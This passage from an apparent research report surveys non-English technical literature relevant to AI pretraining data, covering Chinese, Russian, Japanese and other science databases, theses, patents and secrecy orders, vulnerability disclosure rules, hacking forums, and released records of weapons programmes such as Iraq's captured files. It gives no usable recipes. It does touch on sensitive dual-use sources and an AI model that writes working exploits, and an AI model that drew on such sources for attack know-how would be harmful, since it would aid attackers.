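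New papers also give a poor idea of the accumulated stock, which is what a crawler encounters. CNKI has some 60 million articles from Chinese journals, going back to 1915. China produced about 6.56 million basic-research papers between 1985 and 2024, according to *超越科研排名，如何理解中国基础研究的发展？* (侯 and 李, 2026), an article about a report from Wuhan University and partner institutions. The comparison is loose, because CNKI includes the humanities and professional magazines while the smaller figure leaves out applied research. But China published only 18,983 such papers in 2000, so the large body of English-language Chinese science is recent. Most of what Chinese scientists wrote before then is available only in Chinese, if at all.

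#### What pushes authors towards English or Chinese

For about two decades, Chinese universities rewarded papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), the part of Web of Science that covers natural science. Leading universities made such papers a condition for a doctorate, a job or promotion, and some paid cash for them. The index is overwhelmingly English, so these policies in effect pushed researchers to publish in English.

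The government changed its policy around 2020. Xi Jinping called on scientists to write their papers "on the soil of the motherland", and ministries told universities to stop relying on the SCI. Li and colleagues could not measure the effect because their data end in 2020. It seems to have been modest, since the blue book's figures show still fewer Chinese-language papers in 2025 than in 2016. *总数达5337种 中国科技期刊态势稳步向好* (高, 2026) reports that the new edition again recommends publishing original results first in domestic journals.

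An author can also satisfy the new policy by publishing in an English-language science journal based in China. The number of these journals rose from 302 in 2016 to 556 in 2025, and the number of papers in them more than doubled to 53,700.

#### CNKI and other Chinese databases

CNKI is estimated to hold more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Tsinghua University and an associated company started it in 1995. A presentation by a CNKI representative, 王 (2024), traces its ownership through the technology company Tongfang to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation.

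Published figures for the size of CNKI differ because they count different things. In early 2021, *巧用CNKI，助力学术科研*, from the operating company 同方知网, listed more than 8,800 Chinese journals with over 56.1 million articles. *China Academic Journals*, from CNKI's American distributor East View, now gives more than 10,000 journals and over 60 million articles, and puts coverage at 99.9% of mainland China's academic journals. The 2024 presentation gives more than 500 million documents, but that includes foreign literature, for which CNKI often has only a title and an abstract. NAPSTIC, a Chinese academic search platform, lists 110.2 million journal articles, which must also include many foreign ones because the total is well above any estimate for Chinese journals alone.

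Anyone can search CNKI's titles and abstracts, but most of the full texts are for sale. *行政处罚决定书* (2022), the decision by China's market regulator (国家市场监督管理总局) to penalise CNKI for abusing a dominant position, identifies its main customers as universities, research institutes and public libraries. In 2021 CNKI had exclusive rights to 907 of the 1,956 Chinese journals classed as "core", so it was the only full-text database for nearly half of them. Deng, in *China's antitrust body fines academic database platform owner CNKI US$12.6 million*, reports that the company agreed to end exclusive deals and lower its fees by 30% over three years.

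Wanfang and VIP, two other commercial services, sell much of the same literature. Some journals also post their articles free on their own websites. The largest free collection, run by the national centre for philosophy and social science literature, has 2,608 journals and over 27 million entries, according to GMT8 Press, but it mostly covers subjects far from laboratory science.

### Russia, Japan and Iran

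International databases index Russian-language work poorly. Pradier and colleagues left Russian out of their main comparisons because the records were too unreliable, although it made up more than 0.5% of publications. The national index, the Russian Index of Science Citation, began in 2005 and is hosted on eLIBRARY.RU, a commercial portal with tens of millions of records. Registered users can read some full texts there for free and buy others. CyberLeninka, a free library that opened in 2012, has more than two million articles, many of them from university journals.

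Russian rules have encouraged authors to publish in both Russian and English. Candidates for advanced degrees must publish in journals approved by the Higher Attestation Commission, the state body that oversees degrees, and many of these journals are in Russian. In 2012 a presidential decree set a target of raising Russia's share of papers in Web of Science to 2.44% by 2015, and universities began to reward publication in internationally indexed journals. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the owners of Web of Science and Scopus stopped serving the country. The government suspended its requirements for papers in those indexes and later drew up its own list of journals. The list includes thousands of foreign journals, so authors still have an incentive to write in English, though a weaker one than before.

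Japan has the most open system of the four countries. J-STAGE, run by the government's Japan Science and Technology Agency, carries more than five million articles from learned societies, most of them free. CiNii, from the National Institute of Informatics, searches articles, books and dissertations together and links to full texts where they exist. Medicine is a partial exception because the most complete index of Japanese medical journals requires a subscription.

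Japanese law does not require scientists to publish in a particular language. Hiring committees and international rankings favour English, so researchers tend to publish new findings abroad and use Japanese for reviews, case reports and advice to practitioners. The available records suggest that publishing in Japanese is declining. In the Montréal data, the proportion of journals in Japanese declined over most of the period and fell sharply in the last two years, and the papers in them cited almost only English-language work. The existing literature is still large, with about 3.5 million publications in Japanese by Digital Science's count, more than in any other language except English and German. From 2025 the government requires immediate free access to articles from research funded by its main competitive grants.

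The volume of Persian literature is harder to estimate. Persian is not among the 11 languages that make up more than 95% of OpenAlex, so the hand check included it only as part of a small sample and could easily have missed errors in its labels. In Iran, the Scientific Information Database, run by a publicly funded academic organisation, and Magiran, a private company, both cover Persian journals. The Islamic World Science Citation Center in Shiraz maintains a citation index. Universities and learned societies publish most Iranian journals, which are usually free to read on their own sites.

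Iranian academics need papers in recognised journals for promotion, and doctoral students generally need them to graduate. Papers in internationally indexed journals earn more credit, so many Iranian medical journals publish in English. National science policy also calls for strengthening Persian as a language of science. Authors often use English for laboratory research and Persian for agriculture, public health and engineering problems of local interest. There is no count for Iran comparable to the one for China.

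### Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian and Arabic

South Korea has a government-backed citation index, the Korea Citation Index, and a national search service, RISS, alongside commercial full-text databases. University evaluations give more credit to papers in international indexes, so scientists strongly favour English. The two checks of OpenAlex seem to conflict on Korean. Céspedes and colleagues estimated that millions of Korean-language papers are mislabelled as English, while Zheng and colleagues found few such errors in a sample from South Korean institutions. This may be because the second team could sample only papers whose records named an institution, and such records may be better in other respects too.

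Latin America has built a publishing system that depends much less on English. Latindex, SciELO, Redalyc and LA Referencia, all founded between 1995 and 2012, index or host journals and repositories across the region, and most of the articles are free to read. OpenAlex labels Spanish and Portuguese correctly more than 90% of the time, which Céspedes and colleagues attribute partly to this infrastructure. Several countries' evaluation rules give credit for papers in the national language. Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru publish less in English than Mexico, Chile or Argentina, and Portugal publishes much more in English than Brazil.

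Indonesian has grown the most, from a negligible share of publications in 1990 to 2.69% in 2023, ahead of French at 1.05%. In 2014 a government decree required universities to make their scientific publications openly available, and thousands of journals adopted Open Journal Systems, a free program for running a journal online. Garuda, a government portal, collects many of these journals. Indonesian articles are also often mislabelled, because the journals routinely supply English abstracts.

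Arabic has no single equivalent of CNKI. Algeria and Iraq each run a free national platform for academic journals, and commercial databases sell libraries access to much of the rest. Scientists in the Gulf states and Egypt mostly publish in English, and those in the Maghreb also use French, so the Arabic literature is stronger in law, education and religion than in the laboratory sciences. Digital Science nonetheless lists Arabic among the languages whose share of Dimensions has risen most since the 2010s, though better indexing may explain some of the rise.

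### Theses

Theses are longer than journal articles, which matters for training data. Journals make authors cut methods to a few paragraphs and rarely publish failed experiments. A student has to show an examiner how the work was done and has enough space to do so, so a thesis can include the full procedure, the equipment, the intermediate results and the failed attempts.

The China Dissertations Database, the main Chinese competitor to CNKI's thesis collections, adds more than 420,000 theses a year, according to the City University of Hong Kong (Dongguan) Library. That is about one for every two papers in Chinese-language science journals, though the theses also cover the humanities. If a thesis is ten times as long as an article, a year's theses would contain as much text as 4.2 million articles, about five times the output of those journals. Counting documents therefore greatly understates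 how much theses add to a body of text.

CNKI has roughly ten times as many master's theses as doctoral ones, even allowing for the different dates of the counts. In early 2021 it had 414,730 doctoral theses from 465 institutions. It now has more than 5.6 million master's theses from about 800 institutions, according to East View's *China Master's Theses*.

Theses are also reviewed differently from journal papers. A journal sends a manuscript to specialists who usually have no connection with the author, and an editor can reject it. A supervisor and a few examiners judge a thesis, mainly to decide whether the student deserves the degree, so theses vary more in quality. A journal with a policy on dual-use research can query a manuscript before publication, whereas thesis examiners may never consider dual use. Some universities do withhold or delay theses that involve state secrets, patents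 or a company's confidential information.

Doctoral students often turn chapters into articles, and where a university requires an indexed paper for the degree, at least part of the work is likely to appear in English. The article is shorter, however, and may omit procedural detail. Master's students face less pressure to publish, and many leave research, so their theses are more likely to be the only account of the work, written in the language of the country. The number of such theses is unknown because the large bibliometric studies count articles and conference papers. Theses are not marginal in China, however. The 2024 report on the impact of Chinese journals drew on 338,000 selected theses and 82,000 conference papers, according to 上海交通大学图书馆's *图情新讯* (2025), a university library newsletter.

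Access to theses depends on national rules. Japan has required universities to put new doctoral theses online since 2013, though a summary can replace the full text where there is good reason. Russian institutions must post a dissertation on their websites before the defence, unless it contains state secrets. The Russian State Library has a much larger historical collection, but readers can open much of it only there or at partner libraries. Iranian students deposit their theses with IranDoc, a national institute whose database offers abstracts more freely than full texts. Brazil has required postgraduate programmes to publish theses online since 2006. Most Chinese theses are in subscription databases, and one of these, CNKI, restricted foreign access to its thesis collections in April 2023.

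### Patents and secrecy orders

Patent law offers applicants a temporary monopoly in return for disclosing their inventions. Patent offices in China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Europe and the United States normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, whether or not they later grant the patent, unless the applicant has withdrawn it. Nearly all of these documents are free to read on the offices' websites, which makes patents the most accessible technical literature in several of these countries.

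A patent application is usually written in the language of the office that receives it. A company that wants protection elsewhere has to file there too, and the resulting set of documents, called a patent family, often includes one in English. The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes international applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty in one of ten languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, always with a title and abstract in English. Most Chinese applicants file only at home, so their patents have no English family member, though machine translations are widely available.

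China's patent office now receives about half of the world's patent applications. This share overstates how much useful technical knowledge they contain, because local governments long subsidized filing and many applicants filed inventions of little value to collect the money. The central government ordered these subsidies to end by 2025. China also grants millions of utility models, which are cheaper patents with a lighter examination. They cover only the shape or structure of a product, not chemical compounds or biological processes.

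Patents differ from articles and theses in what they leave out. Applicants want the broadest claim they can get, so a patent may list hundreds of variants when the inventors tested only a few. Applicants also don't want to train competitors. A patent has to enable a skilled reader to make and use the invention, but it need not explain which variant works best in practice or what went wrong during development. A company that thinks it can keep a method secret may not file at all.

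Governments also keep some patent applications secret. In the United States, a 1951 law lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency objects to disclosure, the patent office issues a secrecy order, which stops publication and forbids the inventor to reveal the contents. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed. In recent years, more than 5,000 have been in force at a time. Britain has a similar system.

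China handles defence inventions through a separate office, and its patent law requires a confidentiality review before anyone files abroad for a patent on an invention made in China. Russia treats inventions that contain state secrets under special rules and does not publish them. Japan had no general system for keeping patent applications secret for decades after the Second World War. Since May 2024, its patent office has screened applications in listed fields of technology and referred those that may need to be kept secret to the Cabinet Office, which can block their publication. The government compensates applicants for resulting losses.

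Published patents therefore probably include fewer weapons-relevant documents than all the applications filed. This filtering is far from complete. Officials judge each application by what they consider sensitive when it arrives, and applications filed before Japan's system began, for example, had no such review. Secrecy rules also aim mainly at military technology, so they do not cover most civilian work, such as pesticide patents.

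## Computer security writing and online forums

Security researchers write quickly and briefly, in notices, conference talks, blog posts and forum threads, because a description of a software flaw loses much of its value once users install the fix. Their findings also tend to appear in English sooner than laboratory science does, because people in many countries run the same software and need the same warnings.

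### How a software flaw becomes public

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how vulnerabilities are usually reported and catalogued. Someone who finds one tells the vendor and commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing the details. An authorised organisation gives the vulnerability an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international list. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds a severity score and a list of affected products. CVE and the NVD are both free to read and in English.

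Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, compare vulnerabilities to raspberries because they go bad fast. They cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that in 2018–2019 only nine days passed between a flaw being reported and being patched. Users may take much longer to install the patch, and attackers look for those who haven't installed it. Even so, Mosk found evidence of attacks within three months for only about 1% of the flaws published since January 2024.

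Developers usually release a model months after collecting its pretraining corpus, so many of the software flaws described in the corpus are out of date by then. General knowledge of how programmers make mistakes, and how to find those mistakes, stays useful much longer.

The best models can also find flaws that nobody has written about. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can read a program's code, test guesses about where it might fail, and produce a working attack. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which had no access, while the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The English-language record is therefore growing especially fast. Since such a model can work from the code itself, removing notices about particular flaws from its pretraining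 corpus would probably do little to limit it.

### China's rules of 2021

Before 2021, Chinese researchers and companies could choose whether to tell the government about a flaw, as Dakota Cary explained to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The government had already begun to tighten its control by 2017, when it stopped researchers from travelling to foreign contests that paid for demonstrations of new flaws.

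Three government bodies issued the binding *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. According to a summary by Mok (2021), vendors must patch flaws promptly, help users take precautions, and report each flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry. They also may not release code that demonstrates an attack, exaggerate a flaw's severity, or share details with any foreign organisation except the vendor.

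A Chinese notice that complies with these rules comes out when a repair is available and omits the demonstration code most useful to an attacker. Western researchers face no comparable ban and can post full details at any time. But the rules haven't removed all practical material from the Chinese web. Cary and Del Rosso found that researchers at one company's laboratory had posted many of their successful attack methods online, including some against foreign products.

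The clearest sign of an effect on disclosure comes from CNVD, a database run by China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT. Its section on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. CNVD's total also fell. Cary and Del Rosso think the database was probably waiting for patches before publishing. But if the ministry had been passing its reports to vendors, the flaws should have appeared once the vendors had repaired them. They did not, which suggests some vendors never received the reports. One foreign company told the researchers it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

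The ministry's own platform shares the flaws it receives with the police ministry and CNCERT but does not publish them. CNCERT's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the rules give the intelligence service access to flaws it would not otherwise have seen. Much of this knowledge has therefore moved from public view into government systems, where web crawlers cannot copy it.

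The rules may not be the only cause of the decline. Edwards, in *Red Vulns Rising*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, looked at entries in the Chinese databases that have no CVE identifier. In CNVD, new entries of this kind slowed at about the time of the new rules. In a second database, CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security oversees, they slowed nearly a year earlier and picked up again in 2025.

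The government has not amended the rules, but it is still adding to them. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that 18 Chinese platforms that collect vulnerability reports signed a conduct agreement with the industry ministry's platform in November 2026. The agreement covers how the platforms assess, handle and publish flaws.

### What the Chinese databases add

Early comparisons suggested that China published software flaws sooner than the United States. *The Dragon Is Winning*, a 2017 study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that China's national vulnerability database (CNNVD) was generally faster than its US counterpart (NVD), which waited for voluntary submissions. CNNVD and a Chinese blog covered one serious flaw on the day it was announced, three days before NVD did, and the blog post included demonstration code.

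The exceptions attracted more attention than the general pattern. Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined 300 flaws that had unusually long delays or links to malware used by Chinese hacking groups. It concluded that the intelligence service was probably assessing dangerous flaws for its own use before CNNVD published them. In 2018 Recorded Future reported that someone had since altered publication dates in the database, which is a problem for any study that relies on them.

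Newer studies find that the Chinese databases usually publish flaws after the English ones do. *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 entries from December 2014 to January 2024. For the middle half of the flaws that appear in both CNVD and NVD, NVD published 4 to 37 days earlier. Edwards counted a flaw as public when either CVE or NVD published it, so delays at NVD alone could not make the Chinese databases look early. By that measure, the Chinese databases were first for about 1,400 entries since 2011, well under 1% of the total.

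When the Chinese databases were first, their average lead was about three months, but these flaws tended to be less severe. Some of the leads are probably errors, because people seem to have typed many of the records by hand. In one case, a wrong digit made CNVD appear almost half a year early. Edwards also noticed that many of the supposedly earlier Chinese descriptions closely match the later English ones, and neither database has an accessible change history that would show when the Chinese descriptions were written.

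| Database | Overlap with CVE | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CNVD (China) | 78.6% of entries match (Lin and colleagues) | Within a week of CVE for 27% of shared flaws (Edwards) |
| CNNVD (China) | Includes nearly all CVE entries (Edwards) | Within a week of CVE for 84% (Edwards) |
| JVNDB (Japan) | 98.9% match (Lin and colleagues) | On average 42 days ahead of NVD in 2014–2019, 323 days behind since 2020 (Lin and colleagues) |

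The other 21.4% of CNVD's entries (23,820) are the best candidates for security knowledge that exists only in Chinese. Nearly three-quarters of them concern regional products, particularly Chinese programs for building websites. The entries also give little detail, and 76.6% have no valid link to further information. An attacker could learn from such an entry that a program few people outside China use has a flaw, but not much about how to exploit it. Edwards adds that some entries lack a CVE identifier only because nobody recorded that the flaw is also in CVE.

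Chinese-only entries have become rarer. Lin and colleagues' count averages about 2,600 a year. Mosk found 720 for Chinese firms' products from January 2024 to October 2026, or about 250 a year, though this count leaves out foreign products. Of the 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published in the year to September 2026, 94% were in NVD. A single year may not be representative, because Chinese-only entries tend to come out in irregular batches. Since January 2024, they have made up about 12% of the published flaws in Chinese firms' products. This share is low partly because researchers can get a CVE identifier without the vendor's help. One independent organisation issued 44% of the identifiers for flaws in Chinese firms' products.

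Japan's database adds very little, with only 447 entries that lack a CVE identifier, and it offers content in English as well as Japanese. Russia is harder to assess. Its agency for technical and export control keeps a national database, which Lin and colleagues group with those that closely follow CVE. But Mosk found only ten Russian vendors with any CVE entry since January 2024, so flaws in purely Russian products may have no English record.

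### Forums in Russian and Chinese

Official notices leave out most of the informal exchange between hackers, much of which takes place on forums. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) draws on an archive of 54.5 million posts from 16 forums, which the University of Cambridge keeps for researchers. The archive has nearly as many posts as CNKI has Chinese journal articles, though a typical post is far shorter. The posts range from advice for beginners to working tools.

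Most academic studies of underground forums cover only English ones. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It covers 18 years of posts from an invitation-only forum in Russian and English. The forum had about 1.1 million posts and 85,000 registered members, of whom about 34,000 had ever posted. Russian made up 80% of the paragraphs analysed, and at most 30% of the forum's authors wrote in both languages.

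Mischinger and colleagues tested whether the two groups knew different things by comparing the title and first post of each thread, with the Russian translated into English. Software grouped paragraphs with similar meanings into topics, then compared the keywords of every Russian topic with those of every English one. Of the 1,667 Russian topics, 306 (18%) had no related English topic, and 127 of the 658 English topics (19%) had no related Russian one, so by this measure the Russian speakers' knowledge was no more exclusive than the English speakers'.

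The 18% is also a poor estimate of what is missing from English in general. The researchers compared the Russian posts only with English posts on the same forum, so a topic could count as unique even if English websites covered it thoroughly. Some of the unique topics were entertainment and advice on dealing with the Russian police, but a few contained detailed technical instructions that the English section lacked.

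Access to forums varies considerably. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) surveyed 25 forums for payment-card fraud, mostly in English and Russian. Nine were completely open, more than half had private areas that required special registration, and three charged $50 or $100 to join. These figures are ten years old and cover one kind of crime, but they show that an open forum can still hide some of its content from ordinary visitors and crawlers.

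Chinese-language forums have received less study. In 2008 Jianwei Zhuge, Thorsten Holz and colleagues described an underground economy on the Chinese web in which traders advertised on a public bulletin board and then made their deals by instant message. If that pattern still holds, the public posts are mostly advertisements. Studies of this kind focus on markets and their participants, so they do not measure how much of the technical content is original.

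### Chemical and biological claims on extremist forums

The main issue with weapons instructions on extremist forums is whether they are accurate enough to use. In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian defence researcher, studied the training material on jihadist websites, much of it in Arabic. She found a large amount of material but few organised efforts to teach people with it. Sympathisers mostly maintained the collection, so a manual could circulate without any competent person having checked it.

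In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney argued that online manuals can convey abstract technical knowledge but not the practical skill that comes from doing the work. He was applying Harry Collins's point about lasers to terrorism. The argument is stronger for chemistry and biology than for computing, where a reader can try out instructions immediately.

Neither study tested chemical or biological instructions in a laboratory. Such a test is unlikely to be published, because explaining the errors in a recipe would help readers correct them. Published judgements are therefore general. Analysts have mostly considered the Arabic material crude and unreliable, and they have examined extremist forums in other languages less closely.

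### Practical knowledge or stale copies?

Forums appear to hold practical knowledge that journals leave out. *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (2018) cites studies in which forum users passed on tacit knowledge, attached malware and source code to their messages, and wrote tutorials that readers could use directly to launch attacks. Mistakes on hacking forums can also get corrected, because a reader can try a tutorial the same day and complain if it fails, while posts about growing microbes are rarely tested this way.

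Evidence also suggests that much of the content is trivial or second-hand. On the card-fraud forums, posts other than advertisements were mainly replies to advertisements or contributions to discussions. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a chatbot that held 104 conversations with forum users. One user was testing a technique that had first appeared in public only a month earlier, though the user's experience of trying it may have been new. Other users were reluctant to give details in public threads, so the most valuable knowledge may never appear there.

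The sceptical view is probably right about the typical post, but the forums are so large that they could still contain a substantial amount of useful material. At a hypothetical rate of one post in 100,000 with original and usable instructions, the Cambridge archive would have more than 500 such posts. In computer security, many of these would be out of date before a model trained on them came into use. Methods in chemistry and biology don't expire, but the instructions may never have worked.

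No published study has measured how often non-English forum posts contain usable instructions that had not already appeared in English. Specialists could read a random sample of posts under controlled access, mark those with usable instructions, and search for earlier English accounts of the same content. Researchers could use the topic comparison by Mischinger and colleagues to decide where to look first, provided they compared the Russian posts with the wider English web.

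## Records of past weapons programmes

Staff of state weapons programmes, unlike most forum users, had laboratories and money to test what they wrote down. Governments decide who may read these records. They have mostly opened them to establish guilt or win a political argument, and only after a war or a change of regime.

| Programme | Main holders of the records | Main languages | Who decides on release | What stayed closed |
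|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (biological) | Russian state | Russian | Russian government | Nearly all official files |
| Japan (biological) | American, Russian, Chinese and Japanese governments | Japanese, English, Russian | Each government separately | Many files, for decades |
| South Africa (chemical and biological) | South African state | English, Afrikaans | Truth commission and government | Technically sensitive papers |
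| Iraq (chemical, biological and nuclear) | US military; UN inspectors | Arabic, English | US intelligence officials; UN Security Council | Most captured papers; inspectors' files |

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while expanding a secret programme that dated from the 1920s. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest such programme any nation has undertaken. It continued at least into the 1990s. The official archives are closed, and Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the programme. Russian officials briefly acknowledged it under Boris Yeltsin, but the government now says it never existed.

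Outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from people who worked in it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade on the standard history, a 900-page book published in English in 2012, and interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists. They also used papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. They learned far more from the interviews and other sources than from declassified official records, partly because Western intelligence on the programme had been poor.

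Some of the scientists wrote memoirs. Igor Domaradskij published his in Russian in 1995 and an English version in 2003. Ken Alibek, a former manager of the programme who had moved to the United States, published his in English in 1999. Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that such testimony covers only the part of the programme that passed as civilian. The defence ministry ran the larger and more important part, which is still secret.

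The public record of the Soviet programme is already largely in English and deals mostly with institutes, careers and decisions. The Russian technical files may well have no English equivalent, but they are in closed archives that web crawlers cannot copy.

### Japan's wartime programme

The Japanese army based its biological weapons programme in occupied China, and Unit 731 was its best-known part. Japanese forces burned many of their papers in August 1945. American officials then gave the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues immunity in return for their data, and prosecutors at the main war-crimes trial in Tokyo brought no charges against them. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in December 1949 and published the proceedings the next year in several languages, including English.

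The United States also took home huge numbers of captured Japanese papers on all subjects. It returned most of them in 1958, after microfilming a small selection. American agencies began systematically searching what they still held only around 2000, under two laws described in the Interagency Working Group's *Implementation of the Japanese Imperial Government Disclosure Act*. The group asked agencies for several kinds of material, including anything on chemical and biological warfare or on Ishii, according to Pacific Atrocities Education's *The Japanese Imperial Government Disclosure Act of 2000*. The National Archives announced the result in *100,000 Pages Declassified in Search for Japanese War Crimes Records* (2007).

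The laws covered the US government's own records, so much of this material about a Japanese programme was presumably written in English originally. Some of it had not been secret. An endorsement printed in *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records*, by Drea, Bradsher and colleagues, describes some of the documents as "hiding in plain sight" until archivists indexed them.

Other governments have continued to release records. In 2018 Japan's national archives disclosed a list of 3,607 members of Unit 731. In December 2025 China published Soviet interrogations of members of the unit, together with investigation reports and internal correspondence from 1939 to 1950. Russia had supplied these papers on Japan's programme, though it keeps the files on its own closed. China Daily, a state newspaper, presented the papers as proof that the unit grew bacteria to kill people and not to make vaccines.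 A government can prove that without publishing a usable method, but the interrogators may have recorded technical details along with the confessions.

### South Africa's truth commission

South Africa's apartheid government ran a chemical and biological programme called Project Coast in the 1980s and early 1990s. After the transition to democracy, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated it as part of a wider inquiry into human rights abuses. The commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes hearings held in Cape Town in June and July 1998, which focused on the programme's apparently offensive aspects.

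The commission had to weigh the victims' right to know against the risk of teaching others how to make such weapons. The government, worried about proliferation, wanted the hearings closed. The commission held them in public but withheld documents with sensitive technical content. This compromise was workable because the public mainly wanted to know who had ordered the work, who had paid for it and whom it had harmed. The commission passed similar questions on to a proposed judicial inquiry, including whether company directors had committed fraud and whether drugs made by the programme's companies had ended up on the streets.

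The commission never saw a complete record. Its *National Overview* reports that the previous government had ordered literally tons of security files destroyed, and that the files the security agencies still held were difficult or impossible to consult. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*, the National Intelligence Agency kept destroying documents in defiance of two government moratoria.

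The commission also questioned witnesses in private. These closed hearings dealt with human rights abuses in general, and the justice department released records of them in December 2014. The South African History Archive's *What are the Section 29 hearings?* explains that the archive obtained the records under the country's access-to-information law. Language had little effect on any of this, since South African officials and judges could read both English and Afrikaans.

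### Why the United States posted Iraq's files online

American officials had a much harder time reading the files they captured in Iraq in 2003. *Saddam Hussein's Records of Atrocity* (Montgomery, 2012) puts the total at about 100 million pages. Congressman Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired a hearing on the subject in April 2006, spoke of 48,000 boxes containing 585,000 files and more than 2 million pages. The larger page count is more plausible, because 2 million pages would be only about 42 per box.

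The Pentagon set up a centre in Qatar to sort and scan Iraqi papers. Its staff grew from 12 in May 2003 to about 1,000 in September 2005, and their first priority was evidence of weapons of mass destruction. American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Most of the papers were still untranslated in February 2006, when *Searching Saddam's Hard Drives*, published by the defence commentary site StrategyPage, estimated that translators had dealt with some 50,000 of two million documents, or less than 3%.

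Some Republicans in Congress suspected that the analysts had missed evidence that would justify the war. Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House intelligence committee, and Senator Rick Santorum were among those who pressed the government to put the documents online, where volunteers could translate and search them. The intelligence agencies opposed the idea, but on 16 March 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, began posting documents on a military website.

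ODNI's *Office of the Director of National Intelligence Releases Captured Documents* (2006) states that reviewers had checked the files for anything that might harm national security or the privacy of Americans and innocent foreigners, but that the government had not determined whether the documents were authentic or accurate. Andrew Card, by then a former White House chief of staff, recalled in Fox News' *Iraq Document Web Site Shut After Report of Access to Nuke How-To* that the director, John Negroponte, had warned at the time that "we don't know what's in these documents".

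An ODNI official, Daniel Butler, explained the review to Congress three weeks after the first release. *The Iraqi Documents* (2006), the House Committee on International Relations' transcript, records that linguists with security clearance assessed each document and recommended whether to release it. A single government analyst could then approve the release. The policy was to "be biased toward release", and officials had released more than 70% of what they had reviewed, over 1,300 files in all.

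Butler told the committee that Arabic linguists were scarce, and that those reviewing documents for public release might be needed for the war. At the pace of those first weeks, reviewing all 585,000 files would have taken about 20 years. Rohrabacher wanted the review to go faster and argued that the benefits of openness far outweighed any harm.

Much of the questioning about the review concerned other risks. Butler said that he had helped hold back four documents that were probably forged. Adam Schiff, a Democrat on the committee, worried that papers suggesting Russia had passed intelligence to Iraq during the invasion could damage relations with Moscow if they proved false. He asked who had approved their release, and was unhappy to learn that an analyst's approval had been enough.

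### The warnings and the shutdown

The first known warning about weapons information came that same month, when Demetrius Perricos, who led the UN's weapons inspectors for Iraq, told American officials about a posted file on Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that ODNI took the file down about a week later. Iraq had given the UN inspectors the same document years before, so they were well placed to judge it.

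ODNI kept the site open. Perricos complained to the Security Council in June, according to a report by AFP (2006) based on the New York Times, but papers on Iraq's nuclear research went online in September. In October, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, protested to the agency that supervises it. Reuters' *US scientists protested Web site nuclear data* (2006), which also relies on the Times, quotes an official as saying the objections never reached senior management.

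ODNI closed the whole site on 2 November, after the Times asked about the nuclear papers. The newspaper described about a dozen documents on the nuclear research Iraq did before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts told it that these went well beyond what was available elsewhere on the internet.

It is unclear whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had also warned Washington. Cornwell (2006), in *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website*, reported that the agency had protested privately the week before. The American mission to the agency denied receiving a protest. Later that month an IAEA official told Kerr that the inspectors had raised concerns internally but had not yet contacted the United States when the Times published its story. The official's account is the most credible because it comes from the agency and agrees with the American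 denial.

Experts also disagreed about how dangerous the nuclear papers were. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist and weapons scientist at King's College London, called them very sensitive. An intelligence official compared them to a road map that helps only someone who has a car. Aftergood (2006), in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, argued that the basics of nuclear weapons had long been public and that journalists had been announcing for decades that the secret of the bomb was out. He also expected the affair to make officials more secretive about everything else. No public evidence shows that anyone used the papers to build a weapon.

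### Reading Arabic and recognising a hazard

Aftergood points out that officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before the government published them, and Butler insisted that someone had looked at every one. The linguists could read Arabic but may not have been trained to tell a dangerous technical passage from a routine one, and the criteria that ODNI announced did not specifically mention weapons methods. Weapons specialists outside the review raised the alarm.

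The shortage of Arabic readers contributed indirectly by leaving officials with a huge backlog, which was the main argument for asking the public to help. It also meant that a specialist without Arabic had to rely on someone else's short summary. The UN's complaint in April showed that a hazardous file could pass the review. ODNI then had a clear chance to correct the process by sending every later file on weapons programmes to a specialist, but the nuclear papers got through five months later.

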